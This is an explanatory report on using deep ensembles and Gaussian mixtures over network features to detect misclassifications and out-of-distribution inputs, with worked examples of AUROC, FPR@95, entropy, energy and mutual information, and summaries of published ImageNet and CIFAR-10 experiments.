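# Deep ensembles and Gaussian mixtures for detecting errors and novel inputs: how the number of components changes detection

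## What is being detected, and what counts as a component?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal for photographs, or "spam" and "not spam" for emails. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and an ordinary one cannot decline to answer. A network trained to name animals will label a photograph of an airplane as an animal, sometimes with a probability of 99%. Detection methods give each prediction a second number, which should be high when the label is unreliable, so that a person or another system can step in.

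Two well-known methods for detecting errors and novel inputs combine several components. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks. A *Gaussian mixture* describes the internal activity of one network with several bell-shaped distributions, and treats an input as suspect if its activity falls far from all of them. How many components are worth using depends on the kind of component and on what has to be detected.

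### From a photograph to a probability

Suppose a developer trains a network on photographs of cats, dogs and horses, so that C, the number of classes, is three. The network passes a photograph through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list just before the final layer holds the photograph's *features*; in ResNet-50, a standard image network, it has 2,048 entries. The final layer combines the features into one number per class, the *logits* z(1), …, z(C), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

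p(c) = exp z(c) / (exp z(1) + … + exp z(C))

The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, it turns modest differences between them into near-certainty. For example, a logit 5 above its rival gives odds of about 148 to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

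The probability p(c) need not match how often the network is right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91% when fed random noise.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the animal network receives two photographs. The first shows an airplane. This is an out-of-distribution (OOD), or novel, input because it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and none of the network's labels could be right. The second shows a small long-haired dog, much like the dogs in the training set, but the network labels it "cat". This input is in-distribution, or familiar, but misclassified.

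OOD detection means telling the airplane from the cats, dogs and horses, whether or not the network labelled those animals correctly. Error detection uses only the familiar photographs and means telling the network's wrong predictions from its right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied both problems in one paper, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

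An input can also be novel without causing an error. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape missing from its training data. If it answers "ape", it is correct despite the shift in the input. Most OOD benchmarks avoid this case by using classes the network never learned, so every answer is an error.

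### AUROC and FPR@95 by hand

A detection score ranks inputs, and a threshold turns the ranking into decisions. In this section, a higher score means a more suspect input. Many papers use confidence scores, where a higher score means a less suspect input, but flipping the sign affects neither measure below. Here are ten invented scores for the animal network.

| Photographs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar, labelled correctly | 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 |
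| Familiar, labelled wrongly | 0.10, 0.60 |
| Novel | 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be flagged scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should not. It is 0.5 on average for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. For OOD detection, the four novel and six familiar photographs form 24 pairs. The novel photographs at 0.90 and 0.70 each score higher than all six familiar ones, the one at 0.50 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.25 scores higher than four. The novel photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

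FPR@95 uses one threshold instead of averaging over all of them. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts at least 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs it also accepts, so lower is better. Accepting five of the six familiar photographs would give only 83%, so the detector must accept all six, which puts the threshold just above 0.60. It then also accepts the novel photographs at 0.25 and 0.50, so FPR@95 is 50%.

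This convention, which applies the 95% to familiar inputs, goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), and this report uses it unless stated otherwise. Some papers instead fix the share of novel inputs caught and count false alarms. In error detection, correct predictions take the place of familiar inputs.

The two measures can change by very different amounts. Lowering the 0.60 to 0.35 raises AUROC only from 0.875 to 0.917 but halves FPR@95 to 25%. A few atypical familiar inputs can dominate FPR@95 but have less effect on AUROC, which averages over all the pairs.

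The same ten scores work much worse for error detection. This task uses only the familiar photographs, which give 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a wrong and a right prediction. The error at 0.60 scores higher than all four correct predictions, and the error at 0.10 scores higher than only one, so the AUROC is 5/8, or 0.625.

### Three scores from a single network

The simplest real score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest p(c), where a low value is suspect. *Entropy* takes in the whole list of probabilities:

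H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the classes

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches ln C when the classes share it equally. The third score, *energy*, skips the softmax and works on the logits:

E = −ln (exp z(1) + … + exp z(C))

Higher energy is more suspect. Invented logits for three photographs, all of which the network labels "cat", show how the scores differ.

| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Maximum probability | Entropy | Energy |
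|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8, 3, 1 | 0.992 | 0.05 | −8.01 |
| Long-haired dog | 2, 1.5, −1 | 0.604 | 0.78 | −2.50 |
| Airplane | 4, −1, −3 | 0.992 | 0.05 | −4.01 |

The airplane's logits are the cat's logits minus 4. The softmax removes this difference, so maximum probability and entropy are the same for both photographs, but their energies differ. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the energy score, gives a real example of this kind. A familiar image and a picture of a house number have maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

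A gain on either FPR@95 or AUROC is weak evidence of a gain on the other. Over six sets of novel images, Liu and colleagues found that replacing maximum probability with energy cut average FPR@95 from 51% to 33% but raised average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On the house numbers, FPR@95 improved from 48% to 36% while AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.910.

Energy does not measure only novelty either. In the table, the misclassified dog has higher energy than the airplane, an ordering that is required for error detection but not for OOD detection.

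### Why one score can pass one test and fail the other

Maximum probability and entropy measure uncertainty about which label fits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is different from uncertainty about where the input came from. A network that has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs can confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane shares some of those features. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, contain several objects, so the right label is uncertain even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues used scores based on label uncertainty to separate these photographs from novel ones, the scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

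*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides the best measurements of the split. It tests 21 detection scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes, and separates the familiar images that the network labelled correctly from those it mislabelled. Three scores show the range: maximum probability; KNN, the distance from an input's features to those of its nearest training examples; and GRAM, which compares activation statistics from many layers with those of the training data.

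| AUROC | Maximum probability | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vs right predictions | 0.848 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| Novel vs correctly labelled familiar | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Novel vs misclassified familiar | 0.677 | 0.840 | 0.897 |

GRAM detects novel images well but detects errors no better than chance. Maximum probability is the best of the three at detecting errors, and for that reason it is poor at separating misclassified familiar images from novel ones. A single score could pass both tests if it ranked correct predictions lowest, errors in the middle and novel inputs highest, but it would have to keep all three groups apart.

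Part of the conflict comes from how researchers run the tests. An ordinary OOD benchmark penalizes a score for flagging a misclassified dog, because dogs are a familiar class. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this rewards detectors for accepting wrong answers, and propose leaving misclassified familiar inputs out of OOD tests. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) reports that when these inputs are left out on ImageNet, maximum probability performs comparably to the newer scores it had lagged behind.

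The right test depends on what the system does with a flagged input. If the aim is to withhold every wrong answer, confusing the misclassified dog with the airplane does no harm, because both answers should be withheld. Xia and Bouganis (2022) make this point in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They add that confusing right predictions with wrong ones does cause harm, and that a score designed only to detect novelty may confuse them.

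A system can also use separate scores and thresholds for novelty and error, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The paper opens by comparing a network trained in the ordinary way with one trained using CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved the detection of novel images, in this case handwritten digits, but it made the network worse at ranking its own errors. A claim that a change, such as adding components, "improves detection" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the task.

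### Several networks: the deep ensemble

To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains M networks, its *members*, on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction is the equal-weight average of the members' probabilities:

P(c) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(c), summed over the members m = 1, …, M

Maximum probability and entropy then apply to P just as they apply to one network's output.

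Averaging networks to improve accuracy was already common when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell tested it as a way to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016; conference version 2017). To their knowledge, nobody had done so before. The dominant approach was Bayesian, which meant inferring a probability distribution over a network's weights. This can be done exactly only in theory, and approximating it is laborious. Deep ensembles needed little more than running ordinary training several times, and they suggested training five networks (M = 5) by default. They also tried training on deliberately perturbed images, an optional step that the usual definition of a deep ensemble omits.

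Deep ensembles train every member on all the data. Older ensemble methods often give each member its own random resample to make the members differ, but a resample as large as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made results worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the training examples gave enough variety without it.

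They also tested novel inputs by training the ensemble on handwritten digits, showing it letters of the alphabet, and plotting the entropy of the averaged prediction. As the number of members, M, grew, entropy rose on the letters but stayed low on digits. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which resembles a 1. This fits the method's logic, but it is a little worrying because every member may be equally confident about a novel input that looks like a known class.

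High entropy in the average can arise in two ways. Suppose two members look at a photograph and give cat and dog probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one case, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. The average is an even split. Now suppose both members give an even split to begin with. The average is the same and so is its entropy, 0.693, but in the first case the members contradict each other and in the second they share the same doubt. A standard identity separates the two:

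H(P) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The first term on the right is the members' average entropy. *Mutual information* is the rest of the ensemble's entropy, and it measures disagreement among the members. In the first case, average entropy is 0.325 and mutual information is 0.368; in the second, they are 0.693 and 0. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's. This divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two distributions.

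Researchers often interpret average entropy as noise in the data, which more training examples would not remove, and mutual information as *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited knowledge and could be reduced with more data. The arithmetic holds for any M, but this interpretation is open to dispute. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) cites evidence that the interpretation fails when a small number of networks is used to represent the full range of networks the data would allow. Whether disagreement identifies novel inputs in practice is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

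### Several Gaussians: the mixture over features

A Gaussian mixture needs only one network. It ignores the label probabilities and describes where the training photographs fall in the space of features. Write h for the features of an input and d for the number of features. The mixture assigns h a density

q(h) = Σ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Sₖ), summed over the Gaussians k = 1, …, K

where the weights wₖ are positive and add up to 1. Each Gaussian has a mean μₖ, the centre of a cloud of points, and a covariance Sₖ, which records how far the cloud stretches in each direction. An algorithm estimates all three from the training features. A single Gaussian has the density

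N(h; μ, S) = (2π)^(−d/2) |S|^(−1/2) exp(−D²/2), with D² = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

and D is the *Mahalanobis distance*: the distance from the centre, measured in units of the cloud's spread in that direction. In one dimension it is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean.

The detection score is −ln q(h), which is high where training data are scarce. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) describe this use of a density and observe that h can be any set of numbers computed from the network, not just the last layer's features. Their own method uses a set of existing detection scores as h. The most common arrangement fits one Gaussian to each class, so K = C, and scores each input by its distance to the nearest centre.

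More Gaussians can follow the data more closely. Suppose a single feature describes cats, with equal numbers of long-haired cats around −3 and short-haired cats around +3, each group with a standard deviation of 1. One Gaussian fitted to all the cats is centred at 0, where there are hardly any cats. Its density is 0.126 at 0 and 0.080 at +3, so an airplane with a feature value of 0 would get a higher density than a typical cat. With one Gaussian on each group, the density drops to 0.004 at 0 and rises to 0.199 at +3.

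### Why the two kinds of component differ

The formulas for P(c) and q(h) are both weighted averages, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call a deep ensemble a uniformly weighted mixture model. But an ensemble averages probabilities over labels for one photograph, while a Gaussian mixture averages densities over feature space and uses no labels unless the developer ties its Gaussians to classes. Adding a network to an ensemble therefore adds another prediction of the label, and adding a Gaussian to a mixture gives a finer description of where the training data lie.

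Adding a member to a deep ensemble means training and running another whole network, whereas adding a Gaussian to a mixture reuses features that one network has already computed. However, each added Gaussian gives the mixture more means and covariances to estimate from the same training examples, which makes them harder to estimate well.

Fitting a Gaussian after training doesn't change the predicted labels, so detectors with K = 3 and K = 30 are tested on the same list of errors. Adding a network to an ensemble changes the averaged prediction and therefore some of the predicted labels, so the list of errors changes too. Jaeger and colleagues warn that any method that alters the classifier in this way creates its own test set for error detection, and that it can raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. An ensemble usually removes mistakes instead. If those mistakes were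 easy to detect, its error-detection AUROC can stay the same or fall even though fewer wrong answers go undetected.

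## Why does averaging several networks improve detection?

A detection score separates familiar from novel inputs well when the gap between the two groups' average scores is large compared with the spread of scores within each group. Averaging the scores of several similar networks narrows the spread but leaves the gap unchanged, so the groups overlap less. The same applies to detecting errors, where the two groups are right and wrong predictions, as long as averaging doesn't change which predictions are wrong.

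### Only the unshared part averages away

Take only the familiar photographs, and let each of M members score every one of them. Some cats will score higher than others. Part of this variation is common to all members. For example, a dark, blurred cat may get a high score from every network. The rest is peculiar to one member, which may have come to rely on a feature that this particular cat lacks. Each score is then a sum:

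score from member m = group mean + shared part + member m's own part

If each member's scores have variance s² and any two members' scores have correlation r, the shared part has variance rs² and the own part has variance (1 − r)s². The shared part is the same number in all M scores, so averaging doesn't change it. The own parts are unrelated to each other, and the average of M unrelated quantities has only 1/M of the variance of one. This gives

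variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/M]

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between several AI agents, derives the same formula by counting covariances. The variance of an average is the sum of all M² covariances between scores, divided by M². Of these, M are between a score and itself and equal s², and the other M(M − 1) are between the scores of two different members and equal rs². If some pairs of members are more correlated than others, r can stand for the average correlation.

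Averaging divides the variance by M when r = 0 and does not reduce it when r = 1. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* derives the same dependence on correlation for the errors of averaged classifiers.

Li (2026), in *Diversification Across Predictors*, applies the formula to forecasts of share returns and calculates how much variance each additional forecaster removes. Going from M to M + 1 members removes s²(1 − r)/(M(M + 1)). With r = 0.6, the second network removes 0.2s², the fifth 0.02s² and the tenth about 0.004s². Averaging can remove at most s²(1 − r) in total, and for any value of r, two members remove half of that amount, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%.

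### What this does to AUROC

Suppose that scores in both groups follow normal distributions with standard deviation s, and that the novel mean is 1.5s above the familiar mean. The difference between a random novel score and a random familiar one is then also normal, with mean 1.5s and a variance equal to the sum of the two groups' variances. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

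AUROC = Φ(gap / √(familiar variance + novel variance))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) includes a derivation. For one network, the number inside Φ is 1.5/√2, or 1.061, and the AUROC is 0.856. For an average of M networks, 1.061 is divided by √(r + (1 − r)/M). With r = 0.6 and M = 5, the variance falls to 0.68s², the number inside Φ rises to 1.286, and AUROC reaches 0.901.

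| Correlation between members | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 0.856 | 0.906 | 0.945 | 0.959 | 0.974 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.856 | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.856 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.868 |

As the developer adds networks, AUROC approaches a limit of Φ(1.061/√r), because averaging does not reduce the shared variance rs². Two networks with a correlation of 0.3 do almost as well as ten with a correlation of 0.6. At r = 0.9, even an unlimited number of networks would raise AUROC by only about 0.012.

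The values for M = 2 agree with a formula in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026), a study of combining medical markers. Combining two equally good markers helps most when their correlation is negative and least when it is positive. Networks that differ only in their random seeds are unlikely to be negatively correlated. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) proves that the corresponding correlation between randomized models trained on the same data is never negative.

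### Where the model simplifies

The calculation assumes that all members are equally good. If one network has a gap of 1.5s and another only 0.5s, still with r = 0.6, their AUROCs are 0.856 and 0.638, and the equal-weight average reaches 0.785. This is higher than the mean of the two AUROCs but lower than the AUROC of the better network alone. The formula that Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues use for the best weighted combination gives 0.868, but it requires a negative weight on the weaker network, which subtracts some of the variation the two networks share. A deep ensemble can't use this combination because it weights its members equally.

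The correlation r must also be measured within each group. Over a half-and-half mixture of familiar and novel photographs, the members in the example would have a correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.6, because their scores also shift in the same direction between the groups. Using 0.74 in the formula would underestimate the benefit of averaging. If r differs between familiar and novel inputs but s does not, the average of the two correlations gives the right AUROC.

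The AUROC figures depend on the scores being normally distributed, but the variance formula does not. *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2019) gives an example of a classifier whose scores are far from normal, and notes that this can happen even when every input variable is normal. Maximum probability is also far from normal, since it can't exceed 1 and is close to 1 for many familiar images.

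The model also averages scores, whereas a standard deep ensemble averages probabilities and then computes one score. For entropy, the two results differ by the mutual information. The variance formula therefore describes a detector that averages its members' scores, as some ImageNet detectors do with energy, and is only a guide to how a standard ensemble behaves.

### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

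For one measure of quality, averaging probabilities comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about correlations or normal distributions. *Log loss* is −ln p(y), where y is the true label, so it is large when a network gives the truth a low probability. The function −ln is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values:

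−ln P(y) ≤ (1/M) Σ −ln pₘ(y), summed over the members

On every labelled photograph, the ensemble's log loss is no higher than the average of its members' log losses. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true label. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to get 0.5, so its loss is 0.693.

Jeffares, Liu and colleagues define an ensemble's diversity as the difference, here 0.511, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023). Diversity is zero only when every member gives the true label the same probability. They also show that a similar decomposition holds when an ensemble averages logits instead of probabilities.

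The guarantee applies to the members' average loss, not to the loss of the best member, which was only 0.105 in the example. It also doesn't apply to accuracy. If three members of a two-class ensemble give the true label probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.433, so the ensemble is wrong even though two of its members are right.

Jensen's inequality guarantees even less about detection. An airplane has no true label among cat, dog and horse, so its log loss is undefined. AUROC also depends on how photographs rank against each other, and averaging can make that ranking worse. Suppose both members give a novel photograph a score of 0.5. One member gives two familiar photographs scores of 0.4 and 1.0, and the other gives them 1.0 and 0.4. Each member ranks the novel photograph above one of the two, for an AUROC of 0.5. After averaging, both familiar photographs score 0.7 and AUROC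 falls to zero. Jensen's inequality allows such cases, although the normal model rules them out.

Deep ensembles train their members separately and rely on the differences that arise by chance. Diversity lowers the ensemble's loss, but training the members together to minimise that loss directly gave worse results for all eight network designs that Jeffares and colleagues tested on ImageNet. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together. The jointly trained members had learned to shift their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancelled in the average. This made them disagree on the training images but did not help on new ones.

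### Why random starts lead to different errors

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its loss on the training data. The loss is a function of millions of weights and has many low regions, called basins. The basin that training reaches depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes ensemble members as reliably ending in different basins.

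Two networks can have different weights and still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the weight vectors from two random starts were almost perpendicular. Networks from different starts also disagreed about labels much more than snapshots from a single training run did, despite reaching similar accuracy.

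They then showed the CIFAR-10 networks images of house numbers. Divergence, a measure of disagreement closely related to mutual information, was 0.384 for five separately trained networks and 0.153 for five networks from one training run. It was 0.034 for five networks made by adding random noise to each weight of one solution, with the amount of noise based on the last steps of training. Near-copies of one network take little compute to produce, but averaging them removes little error because they share most of their errors.

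The valleys are not completely separate. The loss rises along a straight line between two solutions, but earlier work had found curved paths between them along which it stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed this and found that accuracy hardly changes along such a path, but predictions do, and these differences in predictions are what matter for an ensemble.

The starting weights and the order of the training examples both contribute to variety among the networks. When Fort and colleagues varied them separately, the starting weights had more effect, though order had a larger effect at higher learning rates, meaning larger training steps. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites a finding that networks can end up joined by a straight low-loss path if they share the first part of training and only then see the examples in different orders. A developer who saves money by branching several members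 off one partly trained network may therefore get less variety.

Even networks trained in fully separate runs are far from independent. By a formula from Fort and colleagues, two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on about 19% of images if their predictions were uncorrelated. The separately trained networks in their experiments disagreed less than that formula predicts. This gap reflects the same correlation as r in the variance formula. The members share data and design, so they also share many of their mistakes.

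### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

Training constrains how a network responds to familiar images but leaves its response to novel ones largely to chance. To measure the effect, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five copies of DenseNet-121, an image network, on ImageNet with different random seeds. The copies had almost identical accuracy, between 74.25% and 74.46%. They then tested several detection scores on novel images, including pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

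RankFeat, one of the scores, removes the strongest single pattern from an image's features before computing energy. Its FPR@95 on iNaturalist ranged from 46.6% with one network to 84.7% with another, while simpler scores varied less.

| FPR@95 on iNaturalist | Best of five networks | Worst of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 55.7% | 61.0% |
| Energy | 52.9% | 60.9% |
| RankFeat | 46.6% | 84.7% |

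A researcher who tested only one of these networks could reach the wrong conclusion about which score is better. Energy had a lower FPR@95 than RankFeat on the network where RankFeat did worst (53.3% against 84.7%), but a higher one on the network where RankFeat did best (60.9% against 46.6%).

The same problem appeared with ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The FPR@95 of a score based on Mahalanobis distance, tested on images of house numbers, ranged from 10% to 45% across the networks.

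The best network depends on the kind of novel input, so a developer can't reliably pick it in advance. With RankFeat, the ImageNet network that did best on iNaturalist came second on SUN, a set of scene images, with an FPR@95 of 44.5% against the winner's 34.7%. An ensemble protects the developer from relying on a single bad network, even if it performs worse than its best member.

Fang and colleagues averaged the networks' logits or features, depending on the score, instead of their probabilities. Averaging four networks cut mean FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 63% to 41% for RankFeat, but only from 58% to 53% for maximum probability. RankFeat's standard deviation also fell from 14 points to 5. The 5-point figure slightly understates the variation between ensembles, because it comes from three random choices of four networks out of the same five, and any two such choices share at least three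 networks.

Fang and colleagues made near-copies of a trained network by slightly shifting its weights in random directions. Ensembles of these copies detected novel images less well than ensembles of separately trained networks, which further supports the link between better detection and separate solutions.

Their theoretical argument is much weaker than their experiments. It assumes two classes, each a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, and linear classifiers, which label an input by the sign of a weighted sum. The novel distribution is a shifted and rescaled version of the familiar one, with the same two labels. Under the proposition, the difference between accuracy on the two distributions, after a transformation, is no larger for the ensemble than for its average member. Because the proposition includes no detection score, it is a result about accuracy under shift rather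 than detection.

The proof also assumes that the members' weight vectors have similar lengths and point in nearly the same direction, which makes the classifiers nearly identical, so averaging them can change little. Without that assumption, the inequality can fail. For example, if two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the shift points halfway between them, the ensemble's discrepancy is √2 times that of the average member. Fort and colleagues found nearly perpendicular weights in real ensembles, although the weights of a deep network aren't directly comparable with those of a linear classifier.

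### Errors that all members share

Averaging can't correct a mistake that every member makes. *Understanding Random Forests* explains this in terms of bias, the error that remains in a model's average prediction over many random seeds. An ensemble has the same bias as any one of its randomized models, and averaging reduces only the variance. If most networks of a given design are as confident about airplanes as about cats, an ensemble with more of them will make the same mistake more consistently.

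Combining different types of model is one way to make their errors less correlated. Li shows that two linear forecasters both miss the nonlinear structure in the data, which puts a lower bound on the covariance of their errors. In a simulation, an ensemble of linear models and two types of neural network had less correlated errors than ensembles of a single type, and averaging improved it more.

The results for detection are less consistent. Fang and colleagues averaged the logits of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, and the energy score detected novel images better with the average than with either network alone on all four test sets. On CIFAR-10, they paired a ResNet-18 with a larger Wide ResNet. FPR@95 on house numbers was 62.7% for the ResNet-18, 21.9% for the Wide ResNet and 27.5% for the pair, so the pair did worse than the stronger network alone. On a set of scenes,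 the pair did better than either network. Networks with different designs may share fewer errors, but they are also less likely to be equally good.

In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) directly varied how strongly networks were pushed towards the same mistake. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own fixed set of backgrounds. A network could then learn either the shape of the digit or the shortcut from background to label. The more backgrounds each digit had, the harder the shortcut was to memorise. In the test, the same backgrounds appeared behind the wrong digits, so a network that used the shortcut would fail.

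The thesis trained small networks with about 62,000 weights each and averaged up to eight of them, repeating each setting 20 times.

| Backgrounds per digit | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | above 91% | small further gain |

Averaging helped most with eight backgrounds, where the gain was 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8) and the share of images labelled according to their background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Because the networks train independently, adding one doesn't change the others, so this fall must come from background errors that cancel in the average. With four backgrounds, averaging hardly helped because most networks relied on the same shortcut. With 32 or more, a single network had already learned the digits, so averaging had little to correct.

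The position and size of the peak depend on the loss function and the test backgrounds. The networks in the table minimised squared error. With cross-entropy, the log loss that most classifiers use, the largest gain was only 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds. When the test used entirely new backgrounds, the largest gain was 21.9 points, at four backgrounds. The experiment also measured accuracy under shift, not detection. Every test image contained a digit that the networks had learned to classify, and Hidayat didn't test whether any score could flag the images that the networks misclassified.

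## Does disagreement between networks reveal novel inputs?

Averaging treats the differences between networks as noise to remove. A long-standing alternative uses those differences to detect novel inputs. Training constrains the networks' answers on familiar photographs but hardly elsewhere, so the networks should agree on familiar photographs and disagree on novel inputs. A score that measures disagreement should therefore flag the novel inputs.

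The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this argument with a training set in which two attributes always occur together. Suppose, for instance, that all the training cats are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors. One network may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. Both label every training photograph correctly, but they disagree about a cat on a lawn. They may not disagree about an airplane, because if it resembles neither animal, each network may split its probability between the two labels.

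### Conflict and shared doubt

Mutual information measures disagreement between members but not uncertainty that they share. If two members predict (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ensemble's entropy is 0.693, the same as if both predict (0.5, 0.5). The mutual information is 0.693 in the first case and zero in the second.

Members cannot disagree strongly when each one's prediction is uncertain. The ensemble's entropy can't exceed ln C, so mutual information can't exceed ln C minus the members' average entropy. Here are invented predictions from two members for two photographs, with probabilities in the order cat, dog, horse.

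| Photograph | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.030 | 0.025 |
| Long-haired dog | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.646 | 0.069 |

The two members choose different labels for the airplane, yet its mutual information is lower than the dog's. With three classes, entropy is at most 1.099, so members with an average entropy of 1.030 can have a mutual information of at most 0.069. The airplane is more suspect than the dog by average entropy but less suspect by mutual information.

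### Five networks and nine kinds of novel image

Xia and Bouganis tested whether this happens with real photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks with different random seeds on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes. The average network mislabelled 19.0% of familiar images and the ensemble 16.3%.

The nine novel sets ranged from unseen ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones to random noise. Six sets fell between these: two of everyday photographs (Caltech-45 and Openimage-O) and one each of plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, and microscope images of bowel cancer. The ninth, ImageNet-O, contains novel images that its makers chose because a trained ResNet labelled them confidently.

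| Score, averaged over the nine sets | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| One network: maximum probability | 0.845 | 66.6% |
| One network: entropy | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| One network: energy | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Ensemble: mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble: average entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Ensemble: entropy of the average | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Ensemble: average energy | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Mutual information from five networks was worse at detecting novel inputs than maximum probability from one network. On iNaturalist, mutual information accepted 90% of the novel images, while single-network entropy accepted 59%.

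The ensemble still improved detection, but little of the gain came from disagreement. The average of the networks' entropies, which does not measure disagreement, achieved nearly all of the gain in AUROC over a single network. Adding mutual information, which measures disagreement, gives the entropy of the average prediction. This raised AUROC by 0.001 and made FPR@95 slightly worse. On iNaturalist, FPR@95 rose from 52% to 57%.

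Xia and Bouganis attributed this to the ceiling on disagreement. Novel images tended to have high average entropy, which kept their mutual information low. Among images with the same average entropy, familiar and novel images also had similar distributions of mutual information, so it added little information. Textures were a partial exception. Their mutual information was slightly higher at a given average entropy, and the entropy of the average detected them better than average entropy did. Abe and colleagues had already published similar plots but drew different conclusions.

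On ImageNet-O, mutual information was the best score. This is probably because the images make individual ensemble members confident, as Xia and Bouganis hypothesize. Low average entropy leaves room for disagreement, and confident members can predict different wrong classes.

They explain the ensemble's overall advantage by treating each member as a separate detector that makes its own mistakes about which images are novel. Jensen's inequality then applies, because even an airplane has a correct label when the two classes are "familiar" and "novel". If a developer rescales each member's score into a probability of "novel", the averaged detector's log loss is at most the members' average log loss. This doesn't guarantee a better AUROC, but it applies to any score, so they also tried energy.

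The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. Energy from one network had a slightly higher AUROC and a much lower FPR@95 than the entropy of five averaged networks. The exception was the unseen ImageNet classes most like the known ones, where averaged energy had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.782 for single-network entropy and 0.798 for average entropy.

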